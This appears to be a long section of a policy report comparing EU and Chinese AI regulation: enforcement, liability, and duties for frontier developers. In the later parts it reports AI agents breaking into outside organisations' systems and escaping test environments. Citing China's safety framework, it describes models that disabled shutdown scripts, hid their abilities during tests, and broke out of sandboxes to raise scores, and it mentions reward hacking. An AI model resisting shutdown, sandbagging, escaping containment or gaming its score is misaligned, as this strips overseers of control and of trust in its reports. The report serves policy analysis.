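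The committees' choices may affect people's rights. For example, a standard for hiring tools that sets how large a sample vendors must check for bias also affects how much bias against a small minority will go unnoticed. A Chinese committee that includes SenseTime or Huawei has the same weakness, but the EU has more ways to correct it. The Commission can refuse to give a poor standard legal force, and the Parliament or a member state can object to one. These checks work only if someone outside the industry understands the standard well enough to find the fault.

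### The speed of the Digital Omnibus

The EU passed the Digital Omnibus in eight months, partly because the Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment. According to Scharpf, every safeguard against the abuse of power gives someone a chance to block a decision, so governments with many safeguards find it harder to act. The EU kept the votes on the Omnibus but skipped the assessment, so people who would lose by the delay it introduced, such as job applicants, had less evidence to use against it.

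The hurry was reasonable for the new dates, because a longer procedure might have ended after companies already had to comply. That reason does not apply to the lasting changes. The Commission could have put the weaker duty on staff training into a separate, slower proposal, and the legislators could have done the same with the change that moved machinery to another law.

In the second part of its comparison, the University of Turku warns that practical adjustments can weaken essential protections in both China and the EU. The Omnibus partly supports this warning, although the elected legislators who accepted the delay also prevented some of the cuts. The CAC softened its generative AI rule in three months without a vote by elected legislators.

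### What surveys of public trust can show

If legitimacy depends on what people believe, a survey seems the obvious way to measure it. Wang reports a survey of 47 countries by the accounting firm KPMG, in which 69% of respondents in China and 35% in the United States thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks. The American figure can't replace a European one, because Americans live under different rules.

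The question was also about AI, not its regulation. People may find AI useful or fear it regardless of how much they trust the regulator or the law. Asking people whether they would accept a regulator's decision that went against them would be closer to Scharpf's definition.

Censorship makes the Chinese figure harder to interpret. Wang says the authorities deleted posts by the law professor Lao Dongyan, who had criticised state surveillance, and censored articles that warned of AI's effect on creative work. Respondents may therefore hide their opinions for fear of trouble, or may never have seen arguments that could have changed their minds.

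Researchers can partly reduce the effect of fear on survey answers with a list experiment. They might show one group four harmless statements and another group the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "AI rules protect officials more than citizens". People say only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.5, about 40% of people probably agree with the sensitive one. The method doesn't correct for missing information, because even honest answers depend on what people have been able to read.

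Even so, the 69% is fair evidence that many people in China like AI. Wang also thinks that many Chinese users are pragmatic and readily adopt a tool that is useful and affordable, and complaints about job losses and fraud do appear online, so it would be wrong to dismiss the figure as a product of censorship. It is weak evidence, however, that people approve of how the state regulates AI.

### A rule that protects minors and censors politics

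China's rule on companion chatbots is hard to judge because it bans both virtual partners for minors and accounts of history that challenge the Communist Party's version. If the rule led to far fewer teenagers becoming dependent on chatbots, a parent would have good reason to accept it, even without having had a say. Wang, a critic of the system, grants that Beijing can act quickly against chatbots that create emotional dependency.

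But the censorship is not a good result in Scharpf's sense. Output legitimacy requires a policy to serve the common good, not the self-interest of those who govern, and a ban on criticizing the ruling party plainly serves the party. A defender could answer that the ban preserves social stability, which most Chinese people want. They may want it, but the ban stops them from openly saying otherwise, so the government cannot treat their silence as agreement.

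It therefore makes sense to judge the provisions separately. Another country could copy the ban on virtual partners for minors without the clause on history, and the ban would work just as well. The protective and political uses of monitoring software are harder to separate. A company that has to notice when a user is suicidal must monitor conversations, and software that searches them for signs of despair can also search them for political dissent. A country that wanted only the protection would need a legal limit on what companies may look for and pass on, and a court that could enforce that limit against the government.

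The protection is also less secure than it looks, and good results can make up for a lack of participation only while they last. If the CAC weakened the protection to help the industry, parents could complain online, as people did about the delivery drivers, but they could not vote anyone out or ask a court to restore it.

An elected Parliament passed the EU AI Act, and people can challenge it in court, but it does not stop a 14-year-old from using a romantic chatbot. Parents and children's organisations in Europe can campaign for an amendment without fear of arrest. Until they succeed, the Act protects children from this harm less than China's rule does, even though Chinese parents had no vote on that rule.

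## Enforcement powers, penalties and practice

China's ban on virtual partners for minors protects a teenager only if companies obey it, and a company that would lose users by obeying has a reason not to. Enforceability is the degree to which regulators or courts can apply a rule to a firm that resists it. It has five parts:

- a clear duty, so that a company and an inspector would agree on whether the company has broken it
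- a way to detect breaches
- a power to compel the company to hand over evidence, change its product or stop offering it
- a penalty large enough to deter
- predictable use of these powers, so that companies can expect similar breaches to have similar consequences

China's rule on the height of AI labels is clear, and breaches are easy to detect. It is hard to tell what the AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation covers or when a company has broken it, because an authority has to prove the system's effect on someone's behaviour and most of the evidence is in the company's logs.

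A fine has to be very high to make up for poor detection. If a company gains €1 million from a breach and the regulator notices one breach in ten, the fine has to exceed €10 million for the company to lose money on average.

### Sanctions in China

The CAC can prevent a company from lawfully launching a chatbot by refusing its filing, and officials do not have to prove harm or go to court.

After launch, officials often start by summoning managers to a meeting and telling them what to fix and by when. They can also have app stores remove the app, or order the company to suspend the service.

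Fines play a smaller part. The April 2023 draft of the generative AI measures included fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, but the CAC dropped them from the final text. Article 21 now refers to the penalties in other laws. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can warn a company, criticise it publicly and order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious.

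Fines under China's Cybersecurity Law rose in January 2026. A company that fails to stop the spread of banned content now faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan in an ordinary case, and up to 10 million yuan (a little over €1 million) if the consequences are especially serious. The managers responsible can be fined up to 1 million yuan.

The Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover. In 2022 the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi just over 8 billion yuan under this and other data laws. A chatbot company therefore risks a far larger fine for mishandling personal data than for failing to make a required filing.

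### Chinese cases involving AI

The November 2025 cases below come from *China TMT*, a newsletter by the law firm Bird & Bird, and the 2026 cases come from The Legal 500.

| Date announced | Breach | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | The companion app Zhumengdao carried content harmful to minors | Shanghai's regulator summoned the company |
| 14 November 2025 | Accounts used AI to impersonate public figures in sales broadcasts | Platforms acted against more than 11,000 accounts |
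| 24 November 2025 | Apps and websites in Shanghai broke rules on generative AI | App stores removed 54 apps, and the regulator penalised three websites |
| 25 November 2025 | Apps left out visible or hidden AI labels, or failed to check for them | Summonses, deadlines for correction and removal from app stores |
| 2026 | Businesses used DeepSeek's name or advertised a "ChatGPT Chinese Version" | The market regulator found that they had misled customers |

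Shanghai's regulator penalised only companies that resisted. When it found five websites breaking the rules for the first time, for instance by skipping a security assessment or offering to ghost-write academic papers, it made them remove the functions concerned but did not penalise them. It also went back to 26 websites that it had previously told to remove functions, and penalised three, which had refused to make corrections.

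Those three penalties were the Shanghai regulator's first under the generative AI measures, which had taken effect 27 months earlier. The regulator had other tools in the meantime, so the gap doesn't mean it ignored AI. But in early 2025, a Shanghai company could reasonably have concluded that it would lose a feature rather than be fined if it broke the rules.

The announcements are poor evidence of how severe the penalties are, because Bird & Bird's summaries give no amounts. The effect of app removals is easier to assess. A company whose app cannot gain new users for a month may lose more than the maximum fine under the Cybersecurity Law.

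### Enforcement in waves

Chinese regulators often enforce through campaigns, inspecting many companies for a chosen set of problems over a limited period. The Shanghai cases came from a campaign called "Sword Pujiang 2025". In April 2026 the CAC started a nationwide campaign against unlawful AI applications, whose targets included missing filings, weak security reviews, poor control of training data, missing labels and false information. In June the CAC opened a platform where the public can report violations, which should help it find breaches between campaigns.

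The longer history of internet regulation in China also suggests that enforcement comes in waves. In November 2020, regulators halted the share sale of the payments company Ant Group. They fined its affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan in April 2021 and also fined Didi in 2022, but by 2023 officials were again promising to support such companies. Angela Huyue Zhang warned that swings of this kind would frighten investors.

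The AI cases alone are too few to establish that enforcement rises and falls. Three of the five announcements came within eleven days, but regulators publicise campaigns and may not publicise routine penalties. Monthly counts of penalties over several years would show whether enforcement itself varies or only the publicity does.

Campaigns allow a regulator with few inspectors to deal with one problem thoroughly, but they make enforcement uneven. A company can neglect its labels until it hears that a campaign is coming, while a competitor may lose its app in April for something that officials tolerated in March. Filing is steadier because the CAC processes applications all year.

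### Who enforces the AI Act

In the EU, the authority that supervises an AI system depends on who built the system and the model it uses. If a German company built a hiring tool on OpenAI's model, a German authority would supervise the tool and the AI Office would supervise the model. If OpenAI built the tool itself, the AI Office alone would normally supervise both, as the European Commission's *Article 75* sets out. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees AI that the EU's own institutions use.

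National authorities can monitor systems remotely, obtain documents, data sets and source code, order corrections and impose fines, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. The maximum fine depends on the breach and, for most companies, is the higher of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover. Article 99, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII*, sets the top rate, and the European Commission's *Article 101* gives the rate for model providers.

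| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Using or selling a prohibited system | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Breaking most other duties on AI systems, such as those for high-risk uses | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving authorities false or misleading information about an AI system | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Any breach by the provider of a general-purpose model, including ignoring a request for information | €15 million or 3% |
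| Use of a prohibited system by an EU institution | €1.5 million |

For AI systems, fines for small firms are capped at the lower of the two figures instead. Article 101 has no such exception for model providers, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could in theory be fined €15 million, though the Commission has to keep fines proportionate.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) calculates that a fine of 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The top fine under China's Cybersecurity Law would be trivial for a company of that size. Larger fines don't necessarily make the EU rules a stronger deterrent, though. Chinese platforms withdrew their companion features in 2026 with no reported fine, probably because they feared something worse than a fine.

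### The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models

The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties of general-purpose model providers since 2 August 2026. It has four main powers, which it would normally use in this order:

1. It requests documents and information.
2. It evaluates the model if the information is not enough, or if its scientific panel of 60 independent experts warns of a systemic risk.
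3. It requests measures. The provider may have to comply with a neglected duty, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.
4. The Commission imposes a fine. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

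In *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission gave itself the right, when evaluating a model, to request its weights and source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off logging, so that the company cannot watch how officials test its model. With the weights, an evaluator could investigate how a dangerous capability arose instead of having to guess from the answers of a public chatbot.

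The same regulation allows the Commission to act before it opens formal proceedings. In an urgent case with a risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market based on an initial finding that the provider has broken the law. This is the closest European equivalent to a refused filing in China, where a provider needs approval before it can start. The Commission instead has to find grounds for stopping a model.

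Timing and staff shortages limit these powers. Models on the market before August 2025 face enforcement only from August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. Christoph describes the office's unit for the riskiest models as small and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain recommending at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

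The AI Office relies partly on outsiders to find breaches. It has opened one channel for general complaints, another for companies that build on someone else's model, and a third for whistleblowers. Only whistleblowers can remain anonymous, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. Anonymity matters most for frontier models, because an employee will probably be the first to notice a concealed test result.

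### The AI Office's first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the recipients. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish trade blog TIC's en la Web, puts their number at more than 30.

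The requests followed incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 11 September a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told providers to "get their house in order" and said the EU could recall models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). Regnier also called the AI Act "fully enforced", although the duties for high-risk systems have not begun.

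In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). By then several civil society groups had urged EU leaders to use the AI Office's full range of powers, including evaluations, removal from the market and fines. They also wanted the EU to check providers' declarations about their own models instead of relying on them.

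The main difficulty in this case is whether the Act applies, rather than the Commission's powers of compulsion. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment. The Act largely excludes development work before release, so a provider could argue that the Act imposed no duty on it at that stage. If a court agreed, the threat of a 3% fine would not deter providers from such conduct.

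No fine or recall had followed by early December. Some critics found the EU too quiet even before the powers began. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* quotes the Digital SME Alliance, a group for small technology firms, describing Europe's response to the first intrusion as "silence". But four months is a short time for such a case. When the Commission gained powers over large online platforms under the Digital Services Act in 2023, it opened its first proceedings within months and imposed no fines in the first year.

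The Commission can also still use that older law against AI. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X under that law, after sexual images made with the chatbot Grok appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

### How many member states are ready

Each member state had to designate two kinds of authority by 2 August 2025, one to supervise the market and one to approve outside assessors. On 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, counted nine states that had appointed both. Another 12 had draft laws, announcements or only one of the two authorities, and six had neither. Of the five most populous member states, only Italy had appointed both.

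A more positive account from the law firm CMS, *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, reports that every member state has notified the Commission of its authorities. The two accounts probably differ in what they count, since many countries already have bodies that check toys, machines or medical devices and will now also check the AI in those products. The institute's count is more relevant to uses that no product regulator covers, such as hiring, but it is probably too low by now because several countries, including Germany and Poland, had bills under way in June.

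Designated authorities also need technical staff. Ireland has named 15 existing bodies, and each will need people who can examine an AI system. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) cites researchers who expect uneven enforcement because so much of the Act depends on national authorities.

The gap in designated authorities already affects enforcement of the prohibitions. Since February 2025, the Act has banned employers from using AI to infer their staff's emotions. An employee in Italy could complain to the National Cybersecurity Agency, but Belgium had no designated market surveillance authority in June 2026, so an employee there would have had to rely on other bodies, such as the data protection authority. The Commission can take a member state to court for failing to appoint a market surveillance authority, but that usually takes years.

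### Claims by people whom AI has harmed

Private lawsuits can make up for some of these weaknesses, because someone who has been harmed can sue without waiting for an enforcement campaign or a new authority.

Chinese courts have mostly applied existing law to AI. In the country's first case on AI hallucination, meaning plausible but false output, the Hangzhou Internet Court held that generative AI is a service rather than a product, so a provider is liable only if it was at fault. The court expected providers to take reasonable technical measures to improve accuracy, set up a way to correct errors, and tell users about the system's limits.

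Claimants can still win under this standard. A court held that hallucination was no defence to a defamation claim over false information produced by an AI search function. In a case about the superhero Ultraman, the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court held that a platform may share liability for copyright infringement if it profits from the infringement and fails to take reasonable precautions. The Beijing Internet Court ruled against a companion app that used a person's name and likeness without permission. These rulings do not generally bind other courts, but the Supreme People's Court publishes selected cases to guide judges, including one in which a court found that AI voice cloning had infringed a person's rights.

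In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to govern claims for harm caused by AI. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a provider's fault had caused the harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

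The EU's new Product Liability Directive, a general law, also covers AI because it treats software as a product. It applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants have to show that the product was defective and caused their harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it.

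The difference would matter if a companion chatbot encouraged a teenager to self-harm and the family sued. In China, the family would have to show that the provider had failed to take reasonable care, though a breach of the companion rule would be good evidence of that. In the EU, they could win even against a careful provider if the chatbot was less safe than people are entitled to expect. The directive covers injury and medically recognised psychological harm.

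The EU's revised Product Liability Directive would not help a rejected job applicant, because it does not cover discrimination alone. The applicant would have to use national equality law, which requires the employer to disprove discrimination once the facts suggest it. But an applicant who cannot see how the software ranked other people may struggle to find those facts. The withdrawn proposal for an AI Liability Directive would have been more useful because it included a right to evidence about high-risk systems.

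### A foreign developer with no local office

Both China's generative AI measures and the AI Act apply to foreign developers that serve local users. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that the AI Office's powers apply wherever a provider has its headquarters. Either set of rules would be hard to enforce against a company that has no staff, assets or revenue in China or the EU and ignores regulators' letters.

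China can do more than the EU about a foreign AI company that won't cooperate. Article 20 of China's generative AI measures lets the Cyberspace Administration of China have other bodies take technical measures against a foreign service that breaks the rules, which in practice means blocking it. The state already filters internet traffic at the border, and app stores check filings. Some users will get around a block, but most won't.

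The EU has no such filter. The Act requires most providers of general-purpose models outside the EU to appoint a representative there, but a company that ignores the Act will ignore that duty too. The Commission could fine the company but would have little hope of collecting the money. It could also order the model's withdrawal, and app stores and business customers would probably comply, but people in the EU could still easily reach the company's website abroad.

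The EU has a hold over the largest American developers because they have European customers and a great deal of revenue to lose. China has a similar hold over foreign companies that want access to its market, as Apple's decision to file its phone AI with Chinese regulators suggests. Neither system has much hold over a developer that offers nothing locally but whose agents break into a local company's computers from abroad. China's amended Cybersecurity Law allows it to freeze the assets of foreign organisations that seriously damage its cybersecurity, but this works only if they have assets within its reach.

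### Freely downloadable model weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, run the model on their own computers and train it to stop refusing requests. A recall can remove the official copy, but no regulator can find all the others.

China's rules mostly leave the release of model weights alone. A group of Chinese experts explained in *Science* that the rules focus on companies that provide AI services and exempt the open release of models, AI Safety in China reports. The group included lead drafters of two scholars' proposals for an AI law and staff of Alibaba and DeepSeek. They also suggested more caution with frontier models because of possible "extreme risks" from misuse. At present, the CAC would normally deal with the start-up that turns the weights into a public chatbot, since that start-up has to file like any other provider.

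The AI Act gives openly released models lighter duties unless they pose a systemic risk. The developer can therefore still be fined, as can a company that builds a high-risk system on the model's weights. A victim may have more trouble finding someone to sue, because the Product Liability Directive excludes free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside commercial activity.

Regulators have almost no power over someone who runs an open-weight model at home. Neither China's generative AI measures nor the AI Act covers private use, so only ordinary criminal law would apply if that person used the model to attack a hospital's network. A regulator therefore has to act before dangerous weights are published. The Commission's emergency power to keep a model off the market would allow this, but only if the AI Office learns of the danger before the developer uploads the files.

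## What each system requires of frontier AI developers

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess severe risks, reduce them and keep the models secure. China has no binding equivalent. Its most detailed documents on frontier risk are guidance, and its newest binding measure for developers concerns exports.

### When a model counts as a systemic risk

The AI Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. In the lower tier, providers must write technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two.

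The upper tier covers models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk that the most capable models could cause widespread harm, for instance to public health or security. Under Article 51, the Commission presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic calculations.

A common estimate of that figure is 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or parts of words the model learns from. For each token, training uses about six operations per parameter, two to produce a prediction and four to work out the adjustment.

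Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 floating-point operations, well over the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same data would need about 6.3 × 10^24, which is below it.

A model's published parameter count doesn't always show whether it crosses the training-compute threshold. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", in which each token passes through only part of the network, and only the active parameters count in the formula. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). If a model of that size used 50 billion parameters per token and trained on 30 trillion tokens, its estimated training compute would be 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. With 60 billion active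 parameters, it would be just over.

Computing used for later training and for generating synthetic training data also counts toward the threshold. The first of those two hypothetical models would therefore cross the threshold if its developer used another 1.1 × 10^24 operations for fine-tuning.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the training-compute threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computing power used to train it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, taking account of its abilities and number of users, so a developer that uses less compute may still be covered. Training compute is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can calculate it before training begins, when there is no model to test.

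### The four extra duties

Article 55 gives providers of systemic-risk models four duties:

- They must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
- They must assess and reduce systemic risks.
- They must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
- They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

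These duties also apply to foreign providers and open-weight models, so Moonshot must meet all four if Kimi K3 is over the threshold. Breaches can lead to fines and recalls. But the article does not specify which tests a provider must run or how much risk is acceptable.

### The safety chapter of the Code of Practice

The safety and security chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose models answers some of those questions. It contains ten commitments, which amount to roughly this procedure:

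1. The developer writes a framework that explains how it will assess risks, which levels of risk call for stronger safeguards, and who is responsible.
2. It identifies the risks of each model. Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.
3. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. Independent evaluators must take part unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can find nobody qualified.
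4. It decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If not, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back.
5. It secures the weights against insiders and non-state attackers, at the least. This commitment does not cover a model weaker than one whose weights anybody can already download.
6. It sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally before release.
7. It watches for serious incidents and reports them. The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of weights, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm.

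The fourth step is the weakest because developers define acceptable risk themselves. Many published frameworks use words such as "severe" without setting a measurable limit, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer has exceeded the risk it called acceptable.

The Code raises the standard over time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, wrote a sample framework for developers, the *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025). In an annotated version from November 2025, METR notes that signatories promise a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. A framework that was adequate in 2025 may therefore fall short once other developers have better ones.

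The chapter has shaped at least one company's documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets risk tiers for the Code's four compulsory risks and has sections on security, model reports, outside experts and incidents. OpenAI says the framework applies parts of its older Preparedness Framework to specific legal obligations, and that some of its internal practices go further than the law requires. The document shows that OpenAI has a procedure, but an evaluator would have to examine a particular release to learn whether staff followed it.

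Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act, not simply for departing from the Code. When it sets a fine, it takes commitments under the Code into account.

The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. No Chinese developer was on the list. A Chinese company that sells a systemic-risk model in Europe has the same legal duties as OpenAI, but has to find its own way to prove that it meets them.

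### China's AI Safety Governance Framework

The nearest Chinese counterpart to the Code is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, issued it in 2024, followed by version 2.0 in September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. Research institutes and companies helped write version 3.0 under the guidance of the CAC, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

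None of the framework's versions is binding. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described version 2.0 as a possible preview of technical standards and perhaps regulations. Wen Yuheng, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, called version 3.0 guidance rather than mandatory law, but said regulators could use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. His comments come from an interview republished in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). A developer that ignores the framework risks no penalty under it, though the developer may face the same demands later in a standard or a filing review.

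TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) openly discusses loss of control, describing models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, hid their abilities when they recognised a test, and broke out of an isolated environment into real outside systems to improve a score. The last example closely resembles the intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents that prompted the AI Office's first requests for information. The preface also says that self-improving AI could develop faster than people can foresee or control.

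The framework acknowledges the familiar problems of open models but also criticises closed ones, because outsiders struggle to check safety rules that the developer alone designed.

The framework includes guidelines for model developers, principles for grading risks and a long appendix on agents. Its grading criteria include where people use an AI system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. But on catastrophic risk, TC260 calls for research into principles that countries could agree on, and it describes innovation as the first priority.

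Official attention to these risks seems to have grown. In late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it judged this unlikely in the near term, according to *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI. By September 2026 the CAC was flagging loss of control and the combination of AI with biology, according to the newsletter's headlines. These are different bodies, so the change may partly reflect a disagreement between them.

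If the framework's advice becomes a standard, a TC260 group on AI safety set up in March 2026 will probably write it. Its chair, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab, asked members at the first meeting to anticipate frontier risks, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. The group's early priorities include agents and safety guardrails.

Separately, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark in February 2026. It has usually published results without naming the models. The public can learn something about the industry from such results, but they give individual developers little reason to improve. The tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the added risks.

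### Incident guidance, company promises and the safety association

TC260 also published guidelines for AI emergencies on 22 September 2025. According to AI Safety in China, they explain how to classify, grade and respond to an incident but do not explicitly address frontier risks. They are recommendations, and companies face no penalty for disregarding them.

Since November 2025, a binding CAC rule has required companies that run networks in China to report the more serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, with penalties for concealing them. The rule could well apply if an AI agent broke into another company's servers, but probably not if a chatbot explained how to make a pathogen more contagious, because no network would have failed.

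Chinese companies have also made voluntary promises. In December 2024, 17 firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed safety commitments through the AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed industry body. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous behaviour and to protect their infrastructure. Thirteen firms signed further commitments on agents in February 2026. Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, had already joined an international pledge at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. These promises apply only to the signatories and are morally rather than legally binding. A company that is found to have broken one may lose customers' trust.

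The China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in February 2025, has even less influence over what developers do. It is a network of Chinese research institutions that acts as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, and it issues no binding rules. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted in 2025 that a planned world AI organisation would replace it as China's main channel for international work on AI safety.

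In July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed on in Shanghai as founding members of that organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models*. Framework 3.0 names it as a platform for international cooperation, which fits the prediction.

### The October 2026 export controls

Unlike all these documents, the export controls are already partly binding on companies. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies whose export China prohibits or restricts. The public could comment on the list until 15 November. In the meantime, anyone exporting a listed technology must register first, according to MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026).

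Registration applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for foreign use, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can also require it in other cases. The company reports who will receive the technology, where, for what purpose and at what expected price. The main items listed in the announcement do not include safety tests.

The proposed list targets top-ranked foundation models and advanced agents, but also covers chip design and large computing clusters (DIGITIMES, *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents*, 2026). It would prohibit the export of AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and of the core technology of large models trained on "national key sensitive data", according to the ministry and Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*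 (2026). AI that helps find software vulnerabilities would be restricted, so exporters would need a licence.

A ministry spokesperson explained to Xinhua how the rules would treat different ways of offering a model abroad once the catalogue takes effect:

- Installing a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad would count as an export.
- Running it in the developer's own cloud abroad could qualify for an automatic licence.
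- Releasing AI technology as open source would also qualify for an automatic licence.
- Offering access through an API, app or website would not count as exporting the model.

The controls would not cover technology that is already public. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). The procedure was therefore not blocking two of the best-known Chinese developers six days after the announcement.

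The ministry gave safety as one reason for the controls, including the risk that criminals or other non-state groups could get tools for attacking computer systems. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) puts more weight on competition with the United States. The design of the controls mostly supports that reading, since a foreign criminal could still use a restricted model through its API, and the controls do not apply to misuse inside China.

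The ban on exporting malware technology could matter more for safety. Automatic licences can apply only to restricted technology, because prohibited technology cannot be licensed for export. If officials decided that a general model contained the prohibited technology, its developer might be unable to publish the weights. That would be the closest China comes to a binding limit on open release, but the ministry has not said whether it would interpret the ban this way.

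The announcement sets no penalty for failing to register. Under China's existing regulation on technology exports, companies can be fined and prosecuted for exporting a prohibited technology, or a restricted one without a licence. Those penalties would clearly apply to the new items only once the final catalogue is in force.

### The Frontier AI Risk Monitor

Neither the EU nor China publishes comparable safety scores for named frontier models. Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in 2025 to try to fill this gap. At launch it covered models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. The platform tracks cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks, and Concordia describes it as the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks.

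The monitor tests whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as solving hacking problems, and how well it refuses harmful requests or behaves honestly. A capable model with weak safeguards gets a high risk index, while a weak model can get a low one even if it refuses nothing. Companies' own reports use different methods and often cannot show a trend. Concordia avoids both problems by repeating the same tests for every developer.

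In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse had improved in the first quarter while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

The index behind the second result is built from test scores and has no natural unit, so its rise does not mean that a catastrophe had become several times more likely. The rise also depends partly on how the designers weight ability against safeguards. Concordia reported it just after launching version 2.0 of the platform, so the comparison is sound only if Concordia scored older models by the new method. The first-quarter finding is easier to use because developers can see from it where their work is falling behind.

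The monitor also covers only models that Concordia can access, which excludes any that a developer keeps to itself. Better statistics cannot fix this, and Concordia has no power to demand access or delay a release.

### What Chinese developers do in practice

Some Chinese developers have started taking precautions that no Chinese rule clearly requires. According to Concordia AI, GLM-5.3 was released in stages, Moonshot curbed Kimi's use for cyberattacks, and ByteDance set up a new safety department. DeepSeek has worked on "reward hacking", in which an agent scores well without properly doing its task.

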